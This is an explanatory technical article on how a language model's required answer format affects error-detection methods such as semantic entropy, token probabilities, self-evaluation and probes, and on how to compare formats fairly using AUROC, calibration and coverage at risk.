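# How the required answer format changes whether a language model's errors can be detected

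## Answer formats and the detectors that look for errors

A large language model can answer a question with a single letter, a word, a sentence, a structured object for another program to read, or several paragraphs of reasoning that end in an answer. The answer format is the form the developer tells or forces the model to use. Developers mostly choose it for convenience, since a letter is easy to grade and a structured object is easy to parse. But the format also determines what evidence is available for detecting an error when an answer is wrong.

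An error detector gives an answer a score that is meant to be higher when the answer is wrong. Sampling-based detectors run the model on the same question several times and measure how inconsistent the answers are. Logit-based detectors use the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, the word pieces it builds text from. Probes are small classifiers that predict correctness from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes. A developer can also ask the model how sure it is.

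Much of this literature is called "hallucination detection", but authors use the term for different things. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in their titles and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible mistake. "Error" is the safer word because it covers any wrong answer, whether or not the model hedged.

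### One question in five formats

Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and suppose that the model gets it wrong, with Sydney in place of Canberra.

| Format | Possible output | What a detector can read |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from listed options | B | One token, whose probability it can compare with those of the other letters |
| Word | Sydney | A token or two; the probability of one answer may split across several wordings |
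| Sentence | The capital of Australia is Sydney. | Several tokens, most of them about phrasing; samples differ in wording as well as in meaning |
| JSON object | `{"capital": "Sydney"}` | The tokens of the value, amid punctuation and field names that the format dictates |
| Reasoning, then answer | Sydney is the largest city and the best known abroad, so the capital is Sydney. | The written steps, and a final answer whose probability depends on those steps |

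Models give the cleanest probabilities when they answer with the letter of an option. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that their largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, so about 70% of the answers to which a model gave a probability of 70% were right. This depended on the model seeing the lettered options first. Without the list, a model splits its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which are the same answer. The options also have to be concrete answers. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped, and even the largest model, at 52 billion parameters, chose that option too rarely.

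Single-letter answers vary less than free text. Ten samples of a letter can differ only in which letter they contain, while ten free sentences might mention Canberra, hedge, or name a city that no option list included. With a JSON object, a program that blocks every token that would break the format (constrained decoding) makes the braces certain, whatever the model has learned about Australia. In a reasoned answer, once the reasoning has reached Sydney as the answer, the last word is close to certain, even if other answers were still likely three lines earlier.

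### Token probabilities, temperature and sampling

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a number, a logit $z_v$, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(v)=\frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

In sampling, the software then draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The developer sets the temperature $T$. At $T=1$ the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and at zero the software takes the most probable token each time.

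Suppose the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.7 and Canberra 0.3 at $T=1$. At $T=0.1$, Sydney rises to 0.9998. Repeated samples now agree almost every time and the probabilities look nearly certain, so the low temperature that many developers choose for stable answers hides the model's uncertainty. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, measured how much this weakens error detection in twelve models that answer questions about images. They scored each short answer by its most uncertain token. At a temperature of 0.1, the score had an AUROC of 0.62. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Computing the error score from a second pass at temperature 1 raised the AUROC to 0.75, while the user still received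 the low-temperature answer.

### Scores from token probabilities

The simplest logit-based detector asks how probable the whole answer was. For an answer $s$ of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$, the probability is a product over tokens, which people usually write as a sum of logarithms:

$$\log P(s\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)$$

Here $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens already written. Every factor is at most 1, so a longer answer tends to come out less probable whether or not it is true. The usual remedy is to divide the sum by $N$. Perplexity is the same average in another form:

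$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)\Big)$$

Perplexity equals 1 when the model was certain of every token and has no upper limit. Its reciprocal, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, stays between 0 and 1. But averaging can hide an uncertain token. For example, if nine tokens of a ten-token JSON answer have probability close to 1 and the one that carries the fact has 0.6, the geometric mean is 0.95. The answer looks safe even though the model was unsure of the only part that matters.

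Token entropy uses the full distribution at each position instead of the one token that the software drew:

$$H_i=-\sum_v p(v\mid s_{<i},x)\,\log p(v\mid s_{<i},x)$$

A detector can average $H_i$ over the answer or take its maximum, which picks out a single uncertain word. These scores require no extra model run when they come from the same pass that wrote the answer. They do require access to the probabilities, which many commercial interfaces do not provide, as Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*.

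### Disagreement between samples

Sampling-based detectors need only text. The simplest compares the original answer $y$ with $m$ further samples $\tilde y_1,\dots,\tilde y_m$ and reports the share that match exactly, $\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \mathbb{1}(y=\tilde y_j)$. This works for letters but fails for sentences, because it counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement.

Semantic entropy is the standard answer to that problem. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it as a three-step procedure. First, draw several answers to the same question. Second, group those that share a meaning, where two answers share a meaning if each entails the other in the context of the question; a smaller language model trained to recognise entailment makes that judgement. Third, add up the probabilities within each group and take the entropy over groups:

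$$SE(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,\log P(c\mid x)$$

In the paper's example, a model can answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "London", with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers. If the first two are combined because they mean the same thing, the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy falls to 0.33.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the method further and added a discrete version for models that do not reveal their probabilities. It takes the share of samples in each group as that group's probability. Suppose ten samples about Australia fall into groups of seven (Sydney), two (Canberra) and one (Melbourne). Then

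$$SE=-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)=0.250+0.322+0.230\approx 0.80$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten samples with one meaning would give 0, and ten different meanings would give $\ln 10\approx 2.30$. Bouchard and Chauhan rescale the result into a confidence between 0 and 1 by dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1, which here gives 0.65.

The score doesn't depend on which group is right, so seven answers of Canberra, two of Sydney and one of Melbourne would also score 0.80. Semantic entropy measures how scattered the answers to a question are, and it detects errors only to the extent that scattered answers tend to be wrong.

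Grouping sampled answers by meaning often makes errors in sentence-length answers easier to detect. Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and dataset, drawing ten samples at temperature 1 and grading a separate answer written at temperature 0.1. Semantic entropy, which is calculated over the groups, averaged an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy without the grouping. But the grouping can go wrong. In one of their examples, some samples dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, and the method put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer.

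### Asking the model about its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues introduced the self-evaluation score P(true). The developer puts the question and the model's own answer into a new prompt, asks whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False, and reads the probabilities of the two letters. The error score is

$$1-P(\text{true})=1-\frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{A})+p(\text{B})}$$

The check therefore turns an answer in any format into a lettered choice, the format in which Kadavath and colleagues had found the probabilities most trustworthy. The gain is only partial. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(true) was poorly calibrated and typically sat near 50%. Worked examples improved calibration more than they improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own samples before it judged one of them helped more on short answers than on long ones.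 Kadavath and colleagues also found a model's own answers harder to judge than answers from people, perhaps because a model's samples lie close to the boundary between what it would accept and reject.

Verbalized confidence does not use the probabilities. The model writes a figure such as "90%" next to its answer, or writes "UNKNOWN" instead of an answer. This works through any text interface and adds almost no computation, but the evidence for it is weaker. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets using the same procedure. On Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, verbalized confidence averaged an AUROC of 0.58, while a plain comparison of the words in repeated samples reached 0.69.

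### Reading the activations

A linear probe is about as simple as a classifier gets. At some layer of the network and some token position, the model's state is a list of numbers $h$, with at least several hundred entries. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds a constant and squeezes the result into a probability:

$$p(\text{correct}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

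Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to answers that they have already marked right or wrong, and use $1-p$ as the error score. Once trained, a probe adds almost no computation, because the activations come from the same run of the model that processes the answer. It does require labelled data and full access to the model. The answer format affects $h$, because the last token of a letter answer, of a sentence and of a JSON object are at different positions in different texts. Researchers therefore have to choose where to place the probe to suit the format.

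A probe is trained on examples labeled right or wrong, whereas entropy and perplexity measure only how spread out the model's predictions are. A probe can therefore, in principle, detect an error even when the predictions show no uncertainty. But it can also learn patterns that hold only for its training questions.

### Scoring a detector on six answers

Suppose a detector assigns confidences to six answers, three of them right and three wrong. The error score is 1 minus the confidence.

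| Answer | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right |
| 2 | 0.97 | right |
| 3 | 0.96 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.95 | right |
| 5 | 0.93 | wrong |
| 6 | 0.91 | wrong |

To get the AUROC, pair every wrong answer with every right one, which makes nine pairs. In eight of them the wrong answer has the lower confidence. The exception is answer 3 against answer 4. The AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89, which would be an excellent result on a real benchmark. (A tie counts as half.)

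Calibration error is the average gap between mean stated confidence and observed accuracy across bins of answers sorted by confidence. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins of equal size, but this example uses two bins of three answers. The upper bin has a mean confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.67, and the lower bin has 0.93 and 0.33. The gaps are 0.30 and 0.60, so the calibration error is 0.45. This is a very large error, since the detector's confidence averages 95% and it is right half the time.

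Both assessments are correct, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration error depends on their values. If the six confidences were changed to 0.69, 0.67, 0.65, 0.35, 0.33 and 0.31, the AUROC would stay at 0.89 but the calibration error would fall below 0.01. If every answer were given a confidence of 0.5, calibration would be perfect but the AUROC would be 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

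Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. Given some graded answers, a developer can often calibrate the scores by stretching or shifting them, but this doesn't improve the ranking because the scores stay in the same order. Kadavath and colleagues made a similar correction to models trained on human feedback. The models' probabilities looked badly overconfident, and a single temperature change, to 2.5, largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

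Coverage at risk comes closest to what a deployed system needs. Let the system answer only when the error score $u$ is at or below a threshold $\tau$. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Then, as Seifi and colleagues define it,

$$\text{Cov@}r=\max_{\tau}\ \text{Cov}(\tau)\quad\text{such that}\quad \text{Risk}(\tau)\le r$$

With a risk limit of 20%, the system in the example can give only answers 1 and 2, because the third is wrong and would raise the error rate to 33%. Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. With a limit of 25%, it can give four answers, one of them wrong, and its coverage doubles to 0.67. Coverage changes more smoothly in larger sets.

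The models that Seifi and colleagues tested answered 61% of questions correctly on average. If a detector ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, a model with that accuracy could answer 76 of 100 questions within a 20% error limit, 61 correctly and 15 incorrectly. The best single detector allowed an average coverage of 0.46, or 46 questions in 100.

No family of detectors leads on every task. On Llama-3.2-3B, Li and colleagues report averages between 0.659 and 0.665 for all three families: detectors that need only text, those that need probabilities and those that need activations. Individual activation methods ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Semantic entropy averaged 0.625 on the question-answering sets with Llama-3.1-8B, well below the 0.79 from its original tests. Li and colleagues drew five samples instead of ten, used newer models and mixed multiple-choice with open questions, and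 any of these could explain the gap. Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium* that a detector's score always describes a detector and a benchmark together. By their argument, headline figures from different benchmarks, such as the 0.79 and 0.625 for semantic entropy, are not directly comparable.

### Errors that the model repeats with confidence

If all ten samples had been Sydney, the semantic entropy would be 0, the token probabilities would be high, and P(true) would probably be high too. The results would look the same if all ten had been Canberra, the correct answer. No uncertainty signal catches this kind of error well, because there is no uncertainty to measure.

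Farquhar and colleagues said so at the outset. They built semantic entropy for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, the kind that change with the random seed, and excluded consistent mistakes such as common misconceptions absorbed from training data. (They call the arbitrary errors "confabulations". Kim and colleagues use the same word for nearly the opposite, errors that persist however one asks, so the term needs care.)

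Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the gap in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took wrong answers from four open models on two question sets, drew 15 further samples for each, and called an error self-consistent if every sample meant the same as the original answer. They tested detectors on equal numbers of self-consistent and inconsistent errors. The ranges below cover the eight pairings of model and question set, with the probe trained and tested on the same set.

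| Detector | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(true) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy drops from the best of the methods that need no training to roughly chance, and sometimes below it. If every wrong answer in the set has near-zero entropy, the right answers, some of which vary a little, are scored as more likely to be wrong. The probe also performs worse but keeps a useful signal. A probe on a second model's activations as it reads the first model's answer adds more signal, because different models tend to make different consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B made the same consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

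Across nine models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors fell sharply as models grew, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. The models are from 2024, so the exact rates are dated. If the pattern holds, better models will make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors will be self-consistent, the kind that sampling misses.

The TruthfulQA benchmark has 817 questions that target common misconceptions, and most of them invite this kind of error. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran semantic entropy on it with five samples per question and got an AUROC of 0.58. Wrong answers were slightly more scattered than right ones, but the difference was much too small to be useful. Linear probes reached 0.77 to 0.92, while P(true) reached only 0.44 to 0.64 on the four models for which they report it.

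That contrast supports only a narrow claim. Activations carry some information about confident errors that the output does not, and a probe can extract it if its training data contain errors of that sort. The results of Tan and colleagues, whose probes read the models' own answers, also support this claim. The probes in that contrast read right and wrong answers supplied by the benchmark, which is a simpler task than judging text the model has just written. They also transferred badly: after training on TruthfulQA alone, their average AUROC on three other datasets ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model. On those ordinary question sets, P(true) with Qwen2-7B did about as well as the internal signal, with both above 0.9.

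Resampling one prompt also tests only one kind of consistency, since an error may recur across 15 samples but disappear when someone rewords the question. Kim and colleagues therefore varied the wording, the instructions and the temperature, and separated out the errors that no variation corrected. With instructions that asked only for an answer, these persistent errors made up 36% of all errors on two open models. When they added an instruction that allowed "I don't know", the share fell to 4%, and most of the difference became admissions of uncertainty.

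The few errors that remained, which the models asserted even when they had the option not to, were the hardest to detect. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed 50.4% of them on average, though the rate varied widely between methods. The detectors gave their highest scores to answers that already admitted doubt. Among the uncertainty signals that Kim and colleagues compared, those from inside the network detected the remaining errors best, and those that relied on the model's own words did worst.

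## Measuring whether a format makes errors easier or harder to catch

When Kim and colleagues let their models answer "I don't know", the models made different errors, and the ones that remained were the hardest to detect. A new answer format can have both effects, and it can also change how long the answers are and how accurately the software grades them. All of these changes affect the AUROC, so a developer who measures 0.80 for single words and 0.70 for sentences can't yet conclude that sentences make errors harder to detect.

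### The paired comparison

The basic experiment changes the format instruction and nothing else.

1. Run the same model on the same questions in both formats, with the same temperature and the same prompt layout.
2. Extract the final answer from each output and grade it by one standard.
3. Compute the detector's error score for that extracted answer.
4. Calculate AUROC and coverage at risk separately for each format.
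5. Put an interval on the difference by resampling questions.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested small open models on five versions of each prompt. On two tasks that involve labeling a single sentence, moving the instruction away from the sentence lowered accuracy in all ten pairings of model and task, by 0.061 to 0.471. A comparison of two answer formats may therefore be measuring the effect of instruction placement if one format's instruction comes before the question and the other's comes after it.

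For the interval, draw questions at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original set, and keep both answers to every question drawn. Then recompute both AUROCs and record the gap:

$$\Delta_b=\text{AUROC}_{\text{sentence},b}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{label},b}$$

After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) uses this paired bootstrap to compare a larger model with a smaller one, and it works the same way for formats. AUROC is undefined for a resample with no errors or only errors, and *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) discards such resamples. When several questions concern the same passage, their errors tend to occur together, so it is safer to resample passages than individual questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the corresponding formulas for accuracy.

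Pairing helps because a question that is hard in one format is usually hard in the other, so much of the noise cancels. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.75 from 500 answers, 100 of them wrong, has a standard error of about 0.03. The difference between two independent AUROCs with that standard error is uncertain by about ±0.08. If the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.5 across resamples, pairing reduces this to ±0.06, which is still wider than many reported differences. Averaging over several answers per question reduces the uncertainty further. For accuracy, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing and averaging together can reveal differences several times smaller than would otherwise be detectable.

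### Length changes both the scores and the grades

When the score is the product of token probabilities, a one-token label with probability 0.95 scores 0.95, while a 30-token sentence with probability 0.95 at every token scores $0.95^{30}\approx 0.21$. A threshold of 0.5 for both formats would therefore pass the label and fail the sentence. Computing AUROC separately for each format avoids this problem because AUROC depends only on how answers are ranked. But length still affects the ranking when sentences within a format differ in length. A ten-token sentence with probability 0.92 at every token scores about 0.43, so it ranks as safer than the 30-token sentence even though each of its tokens is less probable.

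Automatic graders can have the same bias. Many studies grade free text with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer, gaps allowed. The usual version, F1, combines the share of the reference that appears in the answer (recall) with the share of the answer that appears in the reference (precision). Suppose the reference is "Canberra". The one-word answer scores 1. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 1/6, so

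$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\frac16\cdot 1}{\frac16+1}\approx 0.29$$

Studies commonly set the threshold at 0.3 or 0.5, and at either value this correct sentence counts as an error. Because it is long, it also has a low sequence probability. A detector that flags it is credited with catching an error, even though the sentence is correct.

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) measured how length biases both detector scores and correctness grades, using one-sentence answers from four models. The rank correlation with length was −0.9 for sequence probability, −0.6 for ROUGE-L grades at the 0.3 threshold, and 0 for grades from a large language model acting as judge, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. A detector that only counted tokens was competitive when answers were graded by word overlap, but came last when the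 judge graded them. The bias also affected trained detectors. Scores from a probe trained on ROUGE-L labels had a correlation of −0.7 with length, compared with 0 for a probe trained on the judge's labels.

Four people also graded 450 of the answers. The judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.80 to 0.85 between the judge and the people, and 0.83 to 0.86 among the people. For ROUGE-L, kappa was about 0.2 at a threshold of 0.3 and 0 at a threshold of 0.5.

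Changing the grader can change an AUROC more than most changes of format would. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 on one set of Mistral-7B answers when ROUGE-L graded them, and 0.584 when GPT-4o-mini graded the same answers. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729. Worked examples in the prompt, which bring answers closer to the style of the references, often narrowed the gap between the two graders, from 0.127 to 0.029 for one detector on Llama-3.1-8B. The size of the grading bias therefore depends on the answer format, so it can distort comparisons between formats.

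Even a grader with no length bias can distort the comparison. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ the share marked wrong that really are wrong. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores among answers of the same true correctness, a derivation by Santilli and colleagues simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC}-0.5=(a+b-1)\,(\text{true AUROC}-0.5)$$

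With $a=b=0.9$, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. For all detectors tested on those answers, the AUROC's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. But the factor can differ between formats. If the judge grades labels perfectly and sentences at 0.9, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 on both will appear 0.06 worse on sentences. Better detectors lose more, with 0.90 falling to 0.82 and 0.60 to 0.58. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) also found in practice that grading errors hurt better detectors more.

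Length can also be a real sign of error. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, used responses in which people had marked every claim the source text didn't support. For Llama-2-13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses contained an unsupported claim, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Token count alone reached an AUROC of 0.75 and beat all the uncertainty scores. Within each fifth, its AUROC dropped to between 0.54 and 0.57. Developers can legitimately use length to detect errors, but a detector that needs much more compute should have to outperform it.

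Dividing by length, as perplexity does, doesn't settle the matter. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found that it often overcorrects. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, longer solutions were wrong more often, yet their average uncertainty per token was lower. The paper's correction fits a straight line $\hat u=\alpha L+\beta$ to the error scores $u$ as a function of answer length $L$, and keeps what the line doesn't explain. Where quality really does vary with length, it fits a second line $\hat q$ to graded answers and puts that trend back:

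$$u_{\text{corrected}}=u-\hat u-\hat q$$

The results below are prediction-rejection ratios, not AUROCs. The ratio is 0 if rejecting the most uncertain answers works no better than rejecting at random, and 1 if it works as well as a perfect ranking.

| Score on GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after | Gemma 2 9B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-sequence probability | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
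| Perplexity | 0.30 → 0.38 | 0.25 → 0.36 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.34 → 0.40 | 0.29 → 0.40 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.39 → 0.39 |

Part of the gain on GSM8K probably comes from the second line, which adjusts the score to reflect that long solutions fail more often. Translation quality hardly varied with length, so translation didn't need a second line, and its gains were sometimes larger than those on GSM8K. For Finnish to English with Llama, the ratio for sequence probability rose from 0.19 to 0.47. The correction changed little on summaries.

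When comparing formats, each format should have its own line, fitted on separate questions. A single line fitted to both labels and sentences would mostly describe the gap between the two formats. Another option is to match right and wrong answers by length, as *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) does. After matching, length alone had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53 in all eight pairings of model and dataset.

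### When the grader misses the answer

When a model writes out its reasoning, a grader has to locate the final answer in the text before marking it. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that their own scoring software failed to do this. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, five models had an average accuracy of 0.796 when they answered without written reasoning. When the prompt asked them to think step by step and give the letter on the last line, average accuracy fell to 0.142, below the 0.25 expected from random guessing. The software accepted an answer only if the output, or its last non-empty line, began with the correct letter. The models tended to open with words such as "Let" or "First" and end with a sentence that had the letter somewhere inside it.

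Rescoring the same outputs removed most of the collapse, but the amount left depended on the new scoring rule. Searching backward for a standalone letter gave accuracies of 0.472 to 0.712 across models, 5.9% to 43.0% below what the same rule gave without reasoning. Searching for phrases such as "Final answer: X" averaged 0.755. Feeding the reasoning back to the model and forcing it to write a single letter averaged 0.808, slightly above the score without reasoning. The last two methods differed most on Qwen-2.5-7B, at 0.710 and 0.896, because some of its outputs repeated a letter until they hit the length limit. The forced letter is a new answer that may differ from the one a user would have read in the text, so 0.808 isn't simply the corrected accuracy of the original outputs.

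Karmakar and Chatterjee studied accuracy and calibration, but such a rule would also distort a test of error detection. If the true accuracy was 0.808 and the rule marked only 0.142 of answers right, all of them correctly, then about 22% of the answers it marked wrong were really wrong. Assuming its mistakes were random, the formula above turns a true AUROC of 0.80 into 0.57, and reasoning would appear to have made errors almost undetectable.

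A lenient rule makes the opposite error by crediting an answer that the model mentioned and then dropped. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a model named the correct type of software weakness, later contradicted itself and never settled on an answer. The judge, instructed not to piece together an answer from passing mentions, recorded no answer. Extraction problems also vary by model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested pattern-matching rules on 36 models and found that larger models tend to make fewer formatting errors. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports that pattern matching ranked Gemma-3-27B above Qwen-3-32B on the MMLU exam questions, but human graders reversed the order.

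Confidence scores need the same care, since a probability read at the first token is a poor guide to a letter that appears two hundred tokens later. In one case in the audit, after a change of format instruction, Mistral-7B's calibration error was 0.891 using the raw probability of its label and 0.066 when that probability was divided by the total for all valid labels. Verbalized confidence can also be unavailable for almost every reply. On one task, the software could read a confidence figure from only 0.2% of Mistral's replies under one prompt, but from at least 94% under three others.

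Researchers also have to decide how to count refusals, because a model can refuse when it answers in a sentence but not when it is forced to pick a letter. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as errors, while Agnimo and colleagues drop them from their short-answer test. Either choice is defensible as long as it is the same for both formats.

### A format that removes the easy errors

Suppose the grading is perfect and length has no effect. A model answers ten questions in format A and the same ten in format B. Format B helps it get three more right.

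| Question | Format A: error score, outcome | Format B: error score, outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, wrong | 0.12, right |
| 2 | 0.80, wrong | 0.08, right |
| 3 | 0.70, wrong | 0.05, right |
| 4 | 0.30, wrong | 0.30, wrong |
| 5 | 0.20, wrong | 0.20, wrong |
| 6 | 0.50, right | 0.50, right |
| 7 | 0.35, right | 0.35, right |
| 8 | 0.25, right | 0.25, right |
| 9 | 0.15, right | 0.15, right |
| 10 | 0.10, right | 0.10, right |

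In format A, five wrong and five right answers make 25 pairs, and the wrong answer has the higher score in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. In format B, two wrong and eight right answers make 16 pairs, and the wrong answer has the higher score in 11, so the AUROC is 0.69. The AUROC is lower in format B because that format removed the three errors that were easiest to catch. The two remaining errors and the five answers that were already right have the same scores in both formats.

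Format B is also the better format to deploy. With an error limit of 20%, a system can answer all ten questions using format B but only two using format A.

The remedy is to calculate a second AUROC using only questions with the same outcome in both formats, comparing the errors that occur in both with the answers that are right in both. Here that leaves ten pairs, and the detector ranks five of them correctly in each format, so both AUROCs are 0.50. The detector was no better than chance at catching the errors on questions 4 and 5, and changing the format did not affect that.

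This remedy follows from the arithmetic, and I know of no published test of it on answer formats.

It also has limits. If a model gets 15% of 1,000 questions wrong in each format, the formats can share at most 150 errors, which widens the confidence interval. The shared errors are also likely to be the persistent kind that Tan and colleagues found hard to detect, so the AUROC on them understates the detector's overall performance. The second figure also ignores the benefit of the errors that a format prevents. A comparison therefore needs both results.

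The same concern applies when researchers compare models. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that such AUROCs are not comparable between models, because each model makes different mistakes and its detector therefore has a different task. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), on errors in calls to software tools, argues the opposite, that AUROC is reliable across models with different error rates because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. It is correct that AUROC doesn't depend on the error rate, but it can depend on the kind of error, which is why it fell in the example.

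Higher accuracy doesn't generally come with a lower AUROC. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) found a rank correlation of 0.03 between the two across 523 image classifiers. This is a good reason not to attribute every fall in AUROC to a changed set of errors, though a correlation across many models can't show what happened between two particular formats.

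Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question is also useful because it holds the question's difficulty fixed. A detector may give hard questions high scores whether or not the answer is wrong. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection*, checked for this with models that draw a box around an object in a picture. In 60.8% of cases where one model chose the right object and another the wrong one, their signal correctly identified which model had erred, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that the signal largely reflected the item. A developer could run the same check across formats after converting scores to ranks within each format to put them on the same scale.

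### What a sound comparison must report

- The full prompts, including where the format instruction stands, along with the temperature and the length limit.
- Accuracy in each format, and the number of questions that were right in both, wrong in both, or right in only one.
- The rule that extracts the answer, how often it fails in each format, and how refusals count. Keeping the raw outputs lets others rescore them.
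- The grader's agreement with people on a sample from each format. The judge should be a different model from the one behind the detector, or their mistakes may coincide.
- Which tokens or activations the error score comes from, and how many answers have no usable score.
- Answer lengths, the AUROC of token count alone, and results before and after any length correction.
- AUROC on all questions and on those with the same outcome in both formats, each with a paired interval for the difference.
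- Coverage at a stated error limit, which also credits a format for the errors it prevents.

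## Choosing between a label, a sentence and a long answer

Seifi and colleagues have run much of that comparison for answer length. They tested twelve open models that answer questions about images and have 2 to 72 billion parameters. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, ScienceQA and MMMU, the models replied with the number of an option. MM-Vet required a short free-form answer, FSVQA a full sentence, and LLaVA-Bench a longer open-ended answer. A sixth set, MM-Vet Long, repeated the MM-Vet questions with an instruction to answer in detail. The models wrote every answer at a temperature of 0.1, and GPT-4o marked it right or wrong against a reference.

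The table gives the average AUROC at each length, with coverage at 20% risk in brackets. The number of model runs includes the run that produces the answer. Kernel language entropy is a graded form of semantic entropy.

| Detector | Model runs | Label or short answer | Sentence | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain token, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 (0.32) | 0.60 (0.19) | 0.56 (0.08) |
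| Most uncertain token, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 (0.49) | 0.64 (0.47) | 0.57 (0.09) |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.69 (0.45) | 0.72 (0.65) | 0.72 (0.36) |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.73 (0.47) | 0.64 (0.44) | 0.72 (0.30) |
| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.76 (0.51) | 0.68 (0.56) | 0.74 (0.33) |
| Writing "unknown" when unsure | 1 | 0.61 (0.22) | 0.67 (0.34) | 0.54 (0.00) |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.58 (0.33) | 0.62 (0.39) | 0.61 (0.14) |

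Kernel language entropy has the highest AUROC on short and long answers and the second highest on sentences, but for each question it needs ten extra answers and up to 90 entailment checks by a second model. Token entropy at temperature 1 needs only one extra run and comes within 0.01 of kernel language entropy's AUROC on short answers, but on long answers token entropy is barely better than guessing. P(true) also needs only one extra run, and it does better on sentences and long answers than on short ones.

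Stated confidence was a poor indicator of errors throughout, mainly because the models nearly always wrote the same figure. About 81% of readable replies gave the maximum confidence.

### Why each detector depends on length

The low temperature lowers token entropy more than the softmax alone would, because Seifi and colleagues computed entropy after the software had kept only the most probable tokens that together reach 90% of the probability, a common setting called top-p. Suppose two options have probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1, the first rises to 0.92. This exceeds 90% on its own, so the software discards the second option and the entropy is exactly 0.

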